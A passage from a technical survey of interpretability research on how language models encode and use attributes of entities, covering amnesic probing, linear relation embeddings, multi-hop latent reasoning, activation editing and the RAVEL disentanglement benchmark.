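Much of this information came from the pretrained static word embeddings the networks started with. When the researchers started from random vectors instead, accuracy fell to between 61% and 63%. They also designed an artificial task that depended only on the first letters of two strings, and inserted the letter *c* at random into half of the strings. Probes detected the *c* well above chance, though less accurately in networks with shorter vectors. A network can therefore encode information that its task does not require, especially if its vectors are longer.

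Language models learn to predict text on every subject, so almost any fact about Miles Davis helps them predict some of it. But enrichment adds many attributes to the representation of a name at once, so most of those that a probe can read there are irrelevant to the sentence at hand. Showing that a model never uses an encoding takes much more evidence than showing that the attribute is irrelevant to one sentence.

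### Removing a property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use by deleting a property and checking whether the model's predictions got worse. They train a linear probe to read the property, remove the direction it relies on, train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until no linear probe beats guessing the most common label. Removing a single direction w from a hidden state h gives

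new h = h − ((w · h) / (w · w)) w

For h = (3, 1, 2) and w = (1, 1, 0), the fraction is 4/2, so the new vector is (1, −1, 2). Its dot product with w is 0. The same is true of every word's new vector, so a probe that relies on w gives the same result for every word.

Deleting any directions does some damage, so the researchers also deleted equal numbers of random directions. The table shows how often BERT predicted the right word after each deletion. These words were visible in the input, and BERT got 94% of them right before any deletion.

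| Property | Probe accuracy before deletion | Directions deleted | Right words after deletion | Right words after random deletion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start of a phrase | 85% | 36 | 94% | 94% |
| Type of named entity | 94% | 133 | 83% | 93% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92% | 264 | 62% | 90% |
| Grammatical relation | 76% | 738 | 7% | 12% |

A probe can detect the start of a phrase fairly well, yet deleting this information does not harm BERT's word prediction. Deleting part-of-speech information does far more damage than deleting random directions, so word prediction apparently relies on it. The last row provides almost no evidence, because BERT's vectors have only 768 dimensions and removing 738 leaves 30.

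"Unused" has a narrow meaning here. The researchers deleted the information just before the word-prediction layer, and suggest that BERT may have used phrase boundaries earlier. When BERT had to guess hidden words, as in its training, deleting phrase starts lowered accuracy slightly, from 57.7% to 56.9%. The method also misses any information that linear probes can't find, and it can delete other properties that correlate with the target. So the method can show that one part of a model doesn't need a linear encoding for one task, but not that the encoding has no function.

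### A true attribute behind a false answer

Hernandez and colleagues found a case in which GPT-J holds the right attribute of an entity and gives the wrong one. They used their attribute lens, which applies the LRE for one relation to any hidden state h and then applies the decoder head:

D(LRE(h))

Each relation has its own lens. While GPT-J processes "Bill Bradley was a", one lens reveals the sport the former senator played and another reveals his university, although the text mentions neither.

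The researchers then used prompts to get GPT-J to state falsehoods about facts that it normally gets right. One kind of prompt gives a false sentence twice, such as "The capital city of England is Oslo", and then starts it a third time. The other kind gives the false sentence and includes an instruction to repeat it exactly. They tested 11,891 prompts of each kind and applied the lens to the last mention of the subject, which is *England* in this example.

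| Prompt | Source of the ranking | Truth ranked first | Truth in the top two | Truth in the top three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repeated falsehood | GPT-J's output | 2% | 33% | 41% |
| Repeated falsehood | Attribute lens | 54% | 65% | 71% |
| Instruction to repeat | GPT-J's output | 3% | 17% | 25% |
| Instruction to repeat | Attribute lens | 63% | 73% | 78% |

The lens's constant term can't account for most of this result, because on its own it matched GPT-J's answers in only 17% of cases on average. The vector at *England* must therefore still encode London, even after two statements about Oslo. Another process, presumably attention copying the earlier answer, determines the output.

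The true attribute may still have some influence. After a repeated falsehood, GPT-J ranks the true answer second in nearly a third of cases, as one would expect if recall and copying both affect the output but copying has the stronger effect. Repeating "Oslo" is the right response to an instruction to repeat the sentence, and a good continuation of a text that has already used it twice, so the test doesn't show that GPT-J is mistaken about England or deceptive.

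Models can also fail to produce a fact when the prompt is not misleading. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three open models about 1,700 facts, such as the author of a book or a person's spouse, and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. They trained a linear classifier to judge from the hidden states whether a proposed answer was right. They paired right answers with wrong ones and scored each method by the share of pairs in which it ranked the right answer higher. The classifier's score was on average 40% higher than the best score from the model's output probabilities (57% higher for Gemma-2-9B and 14% higher for Llama-3-8B). For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 samples.

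This classifier's task is easier than that of a probe on a name, because it reads the question together with a proposed answer and only has to recognise whether they match. Its success shows that the models' answers do not reflect everything they compute about the fact, but not that a probe could have read the author from the title alone.

### Recalling a fact and computing with it

A model may also recall an attribute perfectly but fail at simple tasks that depend on it. In a companion study to their work on invented biographies, Allen-Zhu and Li trained models that could give everybody's month of birth with 100% accuracy. They fine-tuned these models on 25,000 questions about whether a person was born in an even-numbered month, then asked about other people. The models failed unless they first wrote out the month. They also failed to compare attributes, such as whether one person's university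 ranks above another's. When there were 100 possible values to rank, accuracy was barely above guessing after 2.5 million training examples.

Training on examples with the month written out did not help the models answer without writing it. Models have trouble when they must retrieve a value from their weights and compute with it before producing a word. The arithmetic is not the obstacle, since GPT-4 could tell whether two small numbers in a question had an even sum without writing the sum down.

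The shape of an encoding may partly explain why a model does not use an attribute that can be read, because an attribute that is easy to read is not necessarily in a convenient form for the model's next step. Suppose a model places people born in spring, summer, autumn and winter at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). A linear classifier can identify the season by scoring the four seasons as *x*, *y*, −*x* and −*y* and choosing the highest score. But no linear formula can separate spring and autumn from summer and winter, since the average of each pair is (0, 0). Similarly, if the twelve months are placed in order around a circle, no linear formula can separate the odd-numbered months from the even-numbered ones. A model's nonlinear layers could make these separations, so the shape of the encoding can't be the whole explanation.

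Allen-Zhu and Li suggested in 2023 that such limits might be inherent in this type of model and hard to overcome by scaling up. Newer results count against this. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) asked models to add two recalled numbers without written reasoning, for instance the age at which Rosalind Franklin died and the number of crusades. Claude Opus 4.5 got 86% of such sums right and Gemini 3 Pro got 89%. Both models are now about a year old. Addition differs from judging parity or comparing ranks, but it also requires computing with facts that the question doesn't supply.

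### Intermediate facts that come too late

To complete the sentence "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to get from the song to John Lennon, whom the text never names, and from him to Yoko Ono. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) built 82,020 questions of this kind and tested six Llama and Pythia models. They looked for the intermediate entity in the hidden state at *Imagine* using Patchscopes, a method that inserts the hidden state into a different prompt and lets the model describe it in words.

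They compared questions that a model answered correctly with questions that it got wrong despite knowing both facts separately. They could decode the intermediate entity in 41% to 78% of cases, depending on the model, including the failures. In Llama-3-8B, the figure was 46% for both successes and failures. Whether a model has identified the performer as Lennon is therefore a poor guide to whether it will name his wife.

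Biran and colleagues propose that the model fails when the intermediate entity becomes available too late. If Lennon becomes available only after the layers that store facts about his marriage, the model cannot retrieve his wife's name. In Llama-3-8B, the intermediate entity first appears around layer 9 in successes and layer 12 in failures. It also appears later in failures in three of the other five models, but slightly earlier in the remaining two.

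As a more direct test, the researchers took a hidden state from a later layer, put it back into an earlier layer at the same token, and let the model continue from there, so that Lennon's vector went through some layers a second time. The model then correctly answered 32% to 66% of the questions it had got wrong. These figures are optimistic, because a question counted as solved if any combination of layers worked, and a model with 32 layers has nearly 500 such combinations. The results show that many failures can be repaired without new information, but not how a model could repair them by itself.

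In longer chains, the final answer can also become readable before an intermediate entity does. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied Patchscopes to questions with up to four steps that GPT-J and Llama-3-8B answered correctly. With two steps, the intermediate entity appeared first, as Biran and colleagues had found. But with four steps in Llama-3-8B, the final answer was decodable from the last token at layer 4.2 on average, and the first intermediate entity was decodable from the subject only at layer 5.6. An intermediate fact can therefore be readable without being a step towards the answer. Liu and colleagues think that early layers recall many loosely related facts at once and later attention layers select among them.

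A model may sometimes answer correctly without using the intermediate fact. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues) gives the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may have seen her name near "United States" so often that it can answer without the year. Biran and colleagues reduced this risk by dropping questions that a model could still answer when the song or the word "performer" was removed. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) ruled out shortcuts by fine-tuning models on invented facts. The models could not combine two invented facts, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. They can therefore take two steps without writing out the first, but not reliably with facts learned in fine-tuning.

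Large models have since become much better at this. Greenblatt tested questions such as which element's atomic number is the age at which Tesla died, chosen so that guessing the most likely answer would be right less than 5% of the time. GPT-4 answered 9.7% of two-step questions correctly. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions correctly. Gemini's reasoning can't be switched off, so Greenblatt wrote the start of its reply and counted any response with visible reasoning as wrong. There is still a small chance that it sometimes reasoned without showing it.

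Smaller models still struggle to infer an attribute from facts in the prompt. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2* (November 2026), Allen-Zhu reported on models with eight billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens. The prompt gave three people's birth years and three statements about who was born in the same year as whom, and the models had to answer directly with a birth year. None reliably beat guessing, which is right a third of the time. Poor recall can't explain this failure, because the prompt contained all the facts.

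### More processing after the name

If the right attribute is available but the model runs out of layers before using it, extra tokens should help, because the model runs through all its layers again for each token. Adding the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question in Gemini 3 Pro's prompt raised the model's score on Greenblatt's two-step questions from 46% to 60%.

Extra tokens also help with questions about a single fact. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni et al., 2026) replaced the written reasoning of Gemini-2.5-Flash with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. Compared with no reasoning, accuracy rose from 21% to 26% on one set of questions and from 46% to 55% on another. Part of the gain could come from turning on reasoning mode itself. But writing the sentence once helped less than repeating it, so the additional processing matters too. On the first set, results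 declined beyond about 2,000 tokens.

If Gemini processes text from left to right, as the open models do, tokens after a name cannot change the name's vector, so the advantage of many repetitions over one must come from later processing. That processing either extracts more from the vector or retrieves the fact from the weights in another way. In both cases, the name's vector was already fully enriched when the first attempt failed.

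Real reasoning helps more than filler, partly because the model recalls related facts. Without reasoning, Gemini gave a wrong name when asked for the 10th king of Nepal. It answered correctly when the researchers gave it the facts about earlier kings that it had recalled while reasoning, with any statement of the answer removed. When they replaced those facts with filler of the same length, it named the seventh king.

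Recalling incorrect facts can also lead a model to a wrong answer. On the second set of questions, Gemini's final answer was right 71% of the time when all the facts it recalled were correct, and 32% when at least one was wrong. Some of this gap exists because hard questions produce more errors in both the recalled facts and the final answers, but a smaller gap remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared attempts at the same question.

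Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, count a fact as encoded if a model can supply it when given the Wikipedia passage that leads up to it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3, the most capable models tested this way, encode 95% to 98% of 2,150 facts, but they fail to recall 25% to 33% without reasoning. The definitions widen this gap, because a fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds at one task, but counts as recalled only if the model answers four questions correctly. Two of the four are reversed, so a model must name the club where Oasis played their first gig and also name the band from the club. With reasoning, models recall 40% to 65% of the facts that they encode but do not recall directly. The study examined only answers, so a fact that a model fails to recall may or may not have a linear encoding at the name.

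## Changing an encoded attribute and watching the answer

Deleting a property shows whether a model's predictions get worse without it. Replacing one value of an attribute with another is a more specific test. If GPT-J names Miles Davis's instrument by reading it from his subject vector, then changing the encoded instrument to guitar while the model runs should change its answer from "trumpet" to "guitar". Researchers have tried this with LREs, with the directions that predict years and populations, and with single neurons.

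### Running an LRE backwards

An LRE computes an output vector from a subject vector, so its inverse should say how to change the subject vector to get a chosen output. Hernandez and colleagues derive the edit from two musicians. Let o be GPT-J's last-layer hidden state after "Miles Davis plays the", and o′ the one after "Cat Stevens plays the", where the answer is "guitar". If one LRE fits both,

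o = βWs + b

o′ = βWs′ + b

Subtracting the first line from the second removes the constant b:

o′ − o = βW(s′ − s)

s′ − s = (1/β)W⁻¹(o′ − o)

Larger edits worked better in practice, so the researchers dropped the factor 1/β. They also replaced the exact inverse with an approximate one, written W†:

Δs = W†(o′ − o)

They add Δs to the vector at *Davis* after one layer and then run GPT-J's remaining layers. The edit succeeds if the first token of the new object becomes the model's top prediction.

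The exact inverse fails because W stretches some directions of the subject vector far more than others, and inverting it means dividing by these stretching factors (the singular values). Suppose W multiplies one direction by 2 and another by 0.01. To change the output by (2, 0.1), the exact inverse changes the subject vector by (1, 10). Nearly all of this edit lies along a direction that hardly affects the output, and the 0.1 it is meant to produce may be mostly error in the linear approximation. A low-rank inverse keeps only the directions with the largest factors, which here gives (1, 0). When Hernandez and colleagues varied how many directions they kept, edits improved up to 256 and then got worse. Faithfulness stayed level because it depends on multiplying by the factors, and multiplying by a tiny one does no harm.

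With the edit, GPT-J continues the sentence about Miles Davis with "guitar live with his band" instead of "trumpet in his band". After a similar edit changes the encoded maker of Siri from Apple to Google, the model writes that Siri has become a huge success within Google Maps. The text stays fluent in these hand-picked examples, and the Siri sentence builds on the new fact.

### How often the edits work

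Edits in GPT-J succeed 81% of the time, averaged over the relations in the dataset. The rate is 92% to 94% for capitals and 90% for sports, but only 55% to 58% for occupations, depending on the wording of the prompt.

Hernandez and colleagues compared this edit to replacing the whole vector at *Davis* with the one for Cat Stevens. Δs is meant to make the first vector resemble the second, so no edit should do better than replacement. For the relations they plotted, LRE edits did about as well as replacement at every layer. They also tried writing the answer directly into the name's position, using either o′ or the decoder head's row for *guitar*. The success of these edits varied across layers in a different pattern, so the LRE edit does not work merely by putting the word "guitar" where later tokens can copy it.

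Relations with more faithful LREs also tend to be easier to edit. The correlation between faithfulness and edit success is 0.84 in GPT-J, 0.85 in GPT-2 XL and 0.83 in LLaMA-13B. Tuning inflates these correlations. The researchers chose the value of β that gave the best correlation, although the edit doesn't use β. At β = 1, the correlation is 0.58. They also chose the layer and number of directions for each relation to maximize edit success. When they chose these settings to maximize faithfulness instead, the correlation was 0.74.

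The same choice of settings helps to explain why edits succeed more often than predictions for almost every relation, because the average faithfulness of 59% was measured at layers chosen to suit the edits. The algebra also makes editing easier, since an error in the constant b can spoil a prediction but cancels out of the edit. In addition, to predict Cat Stevens's instrument, the LRE has to extract it from his vector, whereas the edit takes o′ from the model after the model has computed the answer. The map only has to find some change to the vector for Miles Davis that pushes the output towards "guitar". Successful editing is therefore an easier test of the map than faithfulness, and a high editing success rate for a relation with low faithfulness does not show that the map describes how the model normally computes the answer.

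Edits in late layers fail, and so does replacing the whole vector there, probably because later tokens already contain information about Miles Davis. Edit success often drops at an earlier layer than faithfulness does. A failed edit is therefore poor evidence that the model does not use the encoding, since the model may have already read the attribute.

Merullo and colleagues preferred the editing test to faithfulness because a model early in training often gives the same answer for every subject, and a map that always gives that answer looks faithful. In the OLMo models, editing already worked well for some relations after 41 billion training tokens, about 2% of the total.

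### Moving Karl Popper's year of birth

A musician's instrument can only be swapped for another, but a year of birth can be moved by degrees. Heinzerling and Inui did this with the directions they had fitted by partial least squares, adding a multiple of one direction u to the hidden state:

new hidden state = old hidden state + αu

They varied α in 80 steps from the lowest to the highest score along u among the entities used for fitting. Because a model can partly compensate for a change at a single point, they made the same change in five neighbouring layers and at up to four tokens around the end of the name.

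Llama-2-13B correctly answers that the philosopher Karl Popper was born in 1902. The table shows its answers after edits along two of the directions fitted for birth year. α is scaled so that 1 is the largest edit.

| α | Answer, first direction | Answer, fifth direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 1941 | 2012 |
| 0.7 | 1941 | 1968 |
| 0.4 | 1932 | 1957 |
| 0.2 | 1902 | 1929 |
| 0 | 1902 | 1902 |
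| −0.1 | 1887 | 1882 |
| −0.5 | 1619 | 1882 |
| −0.8 | 1888 | 1880 |
| −1.0 | 1815 | 1880 |

The direction that best predicts an attribute may not be the best one for changing it. Along the fifth direction, the answer rises almost steadily with α, with a rank correlation of 0.98. The first direction covaries most strongly with birth years across people, but the answer follows α less closely along it (0.91) and at one point jumps to 1619.

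For Llama-2-13B, the two kinds of success diverge further when tested on 100 people or places per attribute that were not used in the fitting.

| Attribute | R² of the fitted prediction | Rank correlation between edit and answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Birth year | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Elevation | 0.43 | 0.88 |
| Population | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Longitude | 0.79 | 0.55 |

Elevation is the hardest of these attributes to read from the hidden state but the easiest to change, possibly because the edit moves the hidden state along a general scale from small to large numbers, which would raise almost any numerical answer. Results for longitude may be poor partly because its value jumps between 180° and −180° in the Pacific.

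The correlation also seems to depend on the model's size or training. Heinzerling and Inui report an average of 0.65 for Llama-2-7B and 0.85 for the 13B model, with similar patterns in Falcon-7B and Mistral-7B. The standard deviation for the 13B average is 0.07, which is hard to reconcile with the low values for longitude and population, so the exact figures may not be reliable.

### Jumps and plateaus

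A rank correlation only measures whether the answers come in the right order, and the steps between them are very uneven. Along the fifth direction, the first small step down changes the answer for Popper from 1902 to 1882, and the rest of the range changes it by only two more years. The unedited model gives the population of the German town of Zittau as 40,000. The smallest upward edit raises this to 10 million, and larger ones raise it to 1.3 billion and then 7.5 billion. Heinzerling and Inui note that the last two are familiar as the populations of China and the world. The model may be producing numbers that are frequent in its training text. They also suspect that the way tokenizers split numbers contributes.

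Another possible cause is that the values lie on a curve and the edit follows a straight line. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the hidden states for each answer and found that the seven averages formed a loop. Then they replaced the hidden state with each of 50 points in turn along the straight line from one day's average to another's. Probability jumped between days that are not neighbours, and near the middle of the line an unrelated token was sometimes more likely than any day. When they instead followed a curve fitted through the averages, probability moved through the days in order. The same happened with months, letters and people's ages.

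*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar problem with a model whose predictions for the next number followed a bell curve centred on 300. Moving the hidden states in a straight line towards those for 700 did not reliably produce a bell curve centred on 500, but moving them along the curved path did.

Modell found that years of release lie on a curve in Llama-2-7B, so the same explanation could account for Popper's plateaus, but nobody has shown that it does. Wurgaft and colleagues worked in a late layer and edited answers that the model works out from the question, not stored facts about a name. If the explanation is right, many of the edited vectors in the birth-year experiment lie where the model never places a real person's vector.

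### Single neurons

A neuron in an MLP layer computes one weighted sum of the hidden state, passes it through a nonlinear function, and adds a fixed vector scaled by the result. Gurnee and Tegmark searched the Llama-2 models for neurons whose input or output weights point in nearly the same direction as their probes for place and time. Some of these neurons are fairly good probes themselves. The activation of one neuron in layer 19 of Llama-2-7B has a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. Training on next-word prediction alone produced these weights, so the match is evidence that the model itself reads or writes a direction close to the probe's.

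To test the neuron's effect, they gave the model a title and its creator followed by "was written in 19", so that the next token would indicate the decade. They then held the neuron's activation at the same value on every token and repeated the test with a range of values. This changed the predicted decade for all three works they tested, a famous song, film and book. For comparison, they ran the test on nine other neurons from the same layer. The test used only three prompts, and a neuron doesn't normally have the same activation on every token.

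They also set four neurons to zero, one at a time, and looked for the places in a sample of Wikipedia where the model's predictions worsened the most. The table gives the worst case for each neuron. The last column is computed from the increase in loss, where loss is the negative logarithm of the correct token's probability.

| Neuron | Text before the token | Right token | Probability divided by |
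| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Space, layer 20 | a dry tropical savanna climate (Köppen | *Aw* | 8.2 |
| Another space neuron, layer 20 | one of the tallest active volcanoes in | *Europe* | 7.2 |
| Time, layer 18 | the fourth single from the album | *He* | 9.5 |
| Time, layer 19 | the title of a debut album, *Louder* | *!* | 3.0 |

The effects make sense for the space neurons, since a place's location helps to predict its climate code or continent. For the time neuron in layer 18, most of the ten worst cases mention a date from 1991 to 1993 and continue with a title, so the model may use the period to help identify the album. The neuron in layer 19 is the one that shifts the decade, but the correct token is part of a year in only two of its ten worst cases, so its main function may be something other than dating.

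Zeroing a neuron leaves the rest of the model at its normal values, so it is better evidence about ordinary processing than pinning is. But Gurnee and Tegmark list only the ten worst cases for each neuron. They don't report the average effect or give the same list for randomly chosen neurons, some of which might also have a few plausible-looking worst cases. The evidence supports the claim that the model makes some use of these neurons, but it doesn't show how much the model relies on them.

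### Moving a city on the map

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, tested directly whether changing a city's encoded position affects answers about geography. They worked with two smaller models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, and trained probes to read coordinates. They then altered hidden states in small steps, each of which made the probe's reading slightly better or slightly worse:

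new h = h − (derivative of the probe's error with respect to h)

A plus sign in place of the minus makes the reading worse.

In their first test, the researchers trained a separate classifier to predict a city's country from the model's last layer. Moving the encoded positions in an earlier layer closer to the cities' true locations raised the classifier's accuracy, moving them away lowered it, and random changes made no difference. When they moved Tokyo towards Buenos Aires, the scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and the score for Japan fell, but not by enough to change the predicted country. Because the classifier is not part of GPT-Neo, the test shows that the change carries through to the last layer but does not show that GPT-Neo uses the changed information to choose words.

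In their second test, Chen and colleagues prompted GPT-Neo with a city's name followed by "is located in the country of" and measured how often it predicted the right country. Moving the encoded location 80 steps towards the true one improved accuracy by only 0.18 percentage points, while moving it 80 steps away reduced accuracy by about 50 points, to nearly zero. They conclude from the small gain that the model was already close to its best, and from the large drop that it uses spatial information.

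The collapse is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because the two edits are not equally large. With a linear probe and squared error, each step changes the error by a fixed percentage. If that is 10%, eighty steps towards the truth shrink an error of 1 degree almost to nothing, while eighty steps away increase it to about 2,000 degrees, which is outside the range of real coordinates. Pushing a hidden state that far could ruin the prediction whatever the direction encodes, and the researchers do not report random changes of the same size for this test. A bounded error measure, which they also used, would limit the growth.

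Even if the answer changed as expected, that would not show which attribute the model uses. A probe for coordinates can work largely by detecting countries, and moving a vector along the probe's direction then also changes the encoded country. Naming a city's country does not require its latitude. A better test would use a question that depends on position within a country, such as which of two Japanese cities is further north.

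### The expected answer by an unused route

All these experiments put the model in a state that its designers did not observe in normal use. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how this can mislead. Their example is a tiny network with three units that read a vector of four numbers. It answers A if any unit is active and B otherwise:

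unit 1 = max(0.75x₁ + 0.25x₂ + 0.5x₄ − 0.5, 0)

unit 2 = max(x₂ − 0.5, 0)

unit 3 = max(x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄, 0)

A researcher wants to turn B into A, and adds the average difference between the two groups, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| Vector | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural A, (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Natural A, (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Natural B, (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
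| Natural B, (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B after the edit, (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B after the edit, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Both edits succeed, but the first works only through unit 3, which is never active for a natural input, so its success is not evidence of how the network arrives at A on such inputs. Grant and colleagues also measured three common kinds of intervention in real models and found that all of them move hidden states away from their natural distribution. This can be harmless, for instance if movement in that direction does not affect the later layers.

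It is harder to find out how often real edits go wrong in this way, because nobody knows in advance which route a language model uses. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, avoided this problem by planting extra routes in four models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5-7B. The planted routes are inactive on every test prompt, and switching them off shows which edits depended on them. The tasks were choosing between "he" and "she", and between singular and plural verbs.

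Edits found by optimisation were the most vulnerable to planted routes. When the researchers trained a direction specifically to produce the desired pronoun, 81% to 100% of its successes depended mainly on a planted route, unless the route kept every neuron within its usual range. Measuring how far the edited vector lay from natural ones did not reveal which edits worked by the wrong route. On the pronoun task, those edits were, if anything, closer to natural vectors than the others.

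Liu and Chen also tested the unmodified models. They reran the edits while holding later neurons within their normal ranges, and counted how many successes depended on abnormal activity. For standard edits, at most 0.8% did. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30% of successes on verbs looked suspicious when they barred the optimiser from the most obvious directions. The check misses most wrong-route successes in which each neuron stays within its range and only the combination is abnormal. It caught under 3% of these, compared with 80% to 94% when the planted route pushed neurons outside their range.

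### Whether the unedited answer depends on the encoding

None of the edits to instruments, birth years or cities went through such a check, so readers have to judge their reliability from how researchers made them. Replacing the whole vector for Miles Davis with the one for Cat Stevens uses a vector that the model actually produces, and the result is good evidence that the unedited answer depends on the vector at *Davis*. The replacement does not isolate the instrument, because it also changes the other attributes that the vector encodes.

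The LRE edit is more selective but less natural. It omits the factor 1/β, which makes it 2.25 times as long as the fitted LRE implies for GPT-J. Hernandez and colleagues also picked the layer and rank that gave the most successes, though choosing two settings gives far less opportunity to find a route the model does not normally use than training a direction does. W comes from the model's response to very small changes around real subject vectors, so the model is sensitive to these directions in its normal state, at least near the example subjects. This is a reason to trust an LRE edit more than an equally successful edit along a probe's direction.

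The edits to Karl Popper have no such support. They can push his score beyond the range of real entities, because the researchers take values between the lowest and highest real scores and add them to a vector that already has a score. If scores run from −10 to 10 and a person starts at 6, the largest edit raises his score to 16. Adding the same vector in five layers could push it further still. The small edits are more informative, and some move the answer by 20 to 30 years in the right direction.

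A stricter test would replace only the part of the vector that the edit targets. The researcher would give Miles Davis Cat Stevens's actual values along the LRE's main directions. She would then restore Miles Davis's own values along those directions and replace the rest of his vector with Cat Stevens's. If the first replacement produces "guitar" and the second still produces "trumpet", the normal answer depends on those directions. If both produce "guitar", the model has more than one source for the instrument, and a successful edit changes only one of them.

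If a model uses an encoded attribute, changing it should also affect other answers that follow from it. For example, moving Popper's year of birth to before Einstein's should change the model's answer about which of them was born first. Heinzerling and Inui left open whether answers to such questions depend on where the two people lie along a birth-year direction. *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (2024) examined this question by intervening while models compared two people's years of birth or death, or two places' latitudes. It argues that models make these comparisons in linear subspaces. An edit might produce a later year through a route the model does not normally use, but that route is unlikely to give the right result in comparisons too. Edits that change both kinds of answer consistently are therefore better evidence that the model uses the attribute than edits that change a single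 number.

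## Whether one attribute can be changed without the others

If an attribute has its own encoding, an edit should be able to change that attribute and leave the others alone. Researchers judged most edits to instruments, birth years and countries only by whether the model gave the target answer, so even replacing the whole vector for Miles Davis with the one for Cat Stevens would count as a complete success. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark that also tests whether the other attributes stay the same.

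### Putting part of Tokyo into Paris

RAVEL covers 3,552 cities and 928 Nobel laureates, as well as verbs, physical objects and occupations. It lists each city's country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude, and each laureate's birth year, award year, country of birth, field and gender. Huang and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B on only the entities and prompts it answered most accurately. This left 800 cities, for which the model answered 97% of the prompts correctly, and 600 laureates, for which it answered 94% correctly.

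The test uses an interchange intervention, which gives part of a model's internal state the values that the same part has while the model processes another text. Suppose the model is completing "Paris is in the continent of", and a second text reads "Tokyo is a large city". The researcher takes the hidden state at the last token of each city's name, in the same layer, and computes

new h = h(Paris) + WᵀW (h(Tokyo) − h(Paris))

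The rows of W are perpendicular directions of length 1. The swap gives the vector for Paris Tokyo's values along these directions and leaves its values along all others unchanged. The sentence about Tokyo doesn't mention continents, so the swap can only work if the model includes the continent in the name's vector without being prompted. Every swapped value comes from a vector the model produced, but the model may never produce the combined vector on its own.

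Swapping along a good set of directions for the continent should change only the answer about the continent. The table compares this swap with two trivial ones.

| Prompt | Ideal swap | No swap | Whole vector swapped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paris is in the continent of | Asia | Europe | Asia |
| People in Paris speak | French | French | Japanese |
| Paris is in the country of | France | France | Japan |

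Three scores summarise the results over many pairs of entities:

Cause = share of prompts about the target attribute that get the second entity's value

Isolation = share of prompts about other attributes that keep the first entity's value

Disentangle = (Cause + Isolation) / 2

An ideal swap has Cause, Isolation and Disentangle scores of 1. Leaving the vector unchanged gives a Cause score of 0 and an Isolation score of 1, so the Disentangle score is 0.5. Swapping the whole vector also gives a Disentangle score of 0.5 if every answer changes. A method therefore has to score well above 0.5 to provide much evidence that it can change one attribute without the others.

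### Ways of choosing the directions

The methods differ mainly in how they choose which part of the vector to swap. One method takes the principal components of the hidden states and uses a linear classifier to select those that help predict the attribute. Another method uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a hidden state as a longer list of features, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the state from them. In this test it turns 4,096 numbers into 16,384 features, and a classifier again selects the useful ones. A third method uses an adversarial linear probe, which looks for directions whose removal prevents a linear classifier from predicting the attribute.

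The remaining methods train on interventions. A neuron mask learns which individual numbers in the hidden state to swap so that the model gives the second entity's answer. Distributed alignment search (DAS) has the same goal but can use any directions, which it adjusts by gradient descent. Both can succeed by changing far too much, so Huang and colleagues added multi-task versions that also penalise side effects. For the continent, multi-task DAS minimises

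−log P(Asia, when asked for the continent) − mean of log P(Paris's own value, when asked for another attribute)

The table gives Disentangle scores averaged over all five entity types. "New entities" means the test used entities that were not in the method's training data. "New prompts" means the test used entities from the training data in sentences that were not in it.

| Method | New entities | New prompts |
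| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole vector | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Principal components | 39.5% | 39.1% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Adversarial linear probe | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| Neuron mask | 52.2% | 49.8% |
| Multi-task neuron mask | 53.7% | 53.9% |
| DAS | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1% | 65.6% |

On new entities, the methods that do not train on interventions all score below the 50% they would get without any intervention. The sparse autoencoder and the probe fall just short of 50%, while principal components score more than ten points below it. The sparse autoencoder is at a further disadvantage because it reconstructs the hidden state imperfectly, which alters the state even where nothing is swapped. Multi-task DAS scores highest but is still far from separating the attributes cleanly.

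### Directions for reading and directions for changing

Comparing the probe with DAS helps clarify what successful decoding shows. The next table gives results for new cities. The second column shows how often a linear classifier decodes the right value from the hidden state, and the others give Cause and Isolation scores.

| Attribute | Classifier accuracy | Probe, Cause / Isolation | DAS, Cause / Isolation | Multi-task DAS, Cause / Isolation |
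| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Continent | 96% | 21 / 89 | 86 / 67 | 69 / 92 |
| Country | 78% | 56 / 38 | 84 / 30 | 66 / 83 |
| Time zone | 68% | 50 / 41 | 74 / 71 | 62 / 93 |
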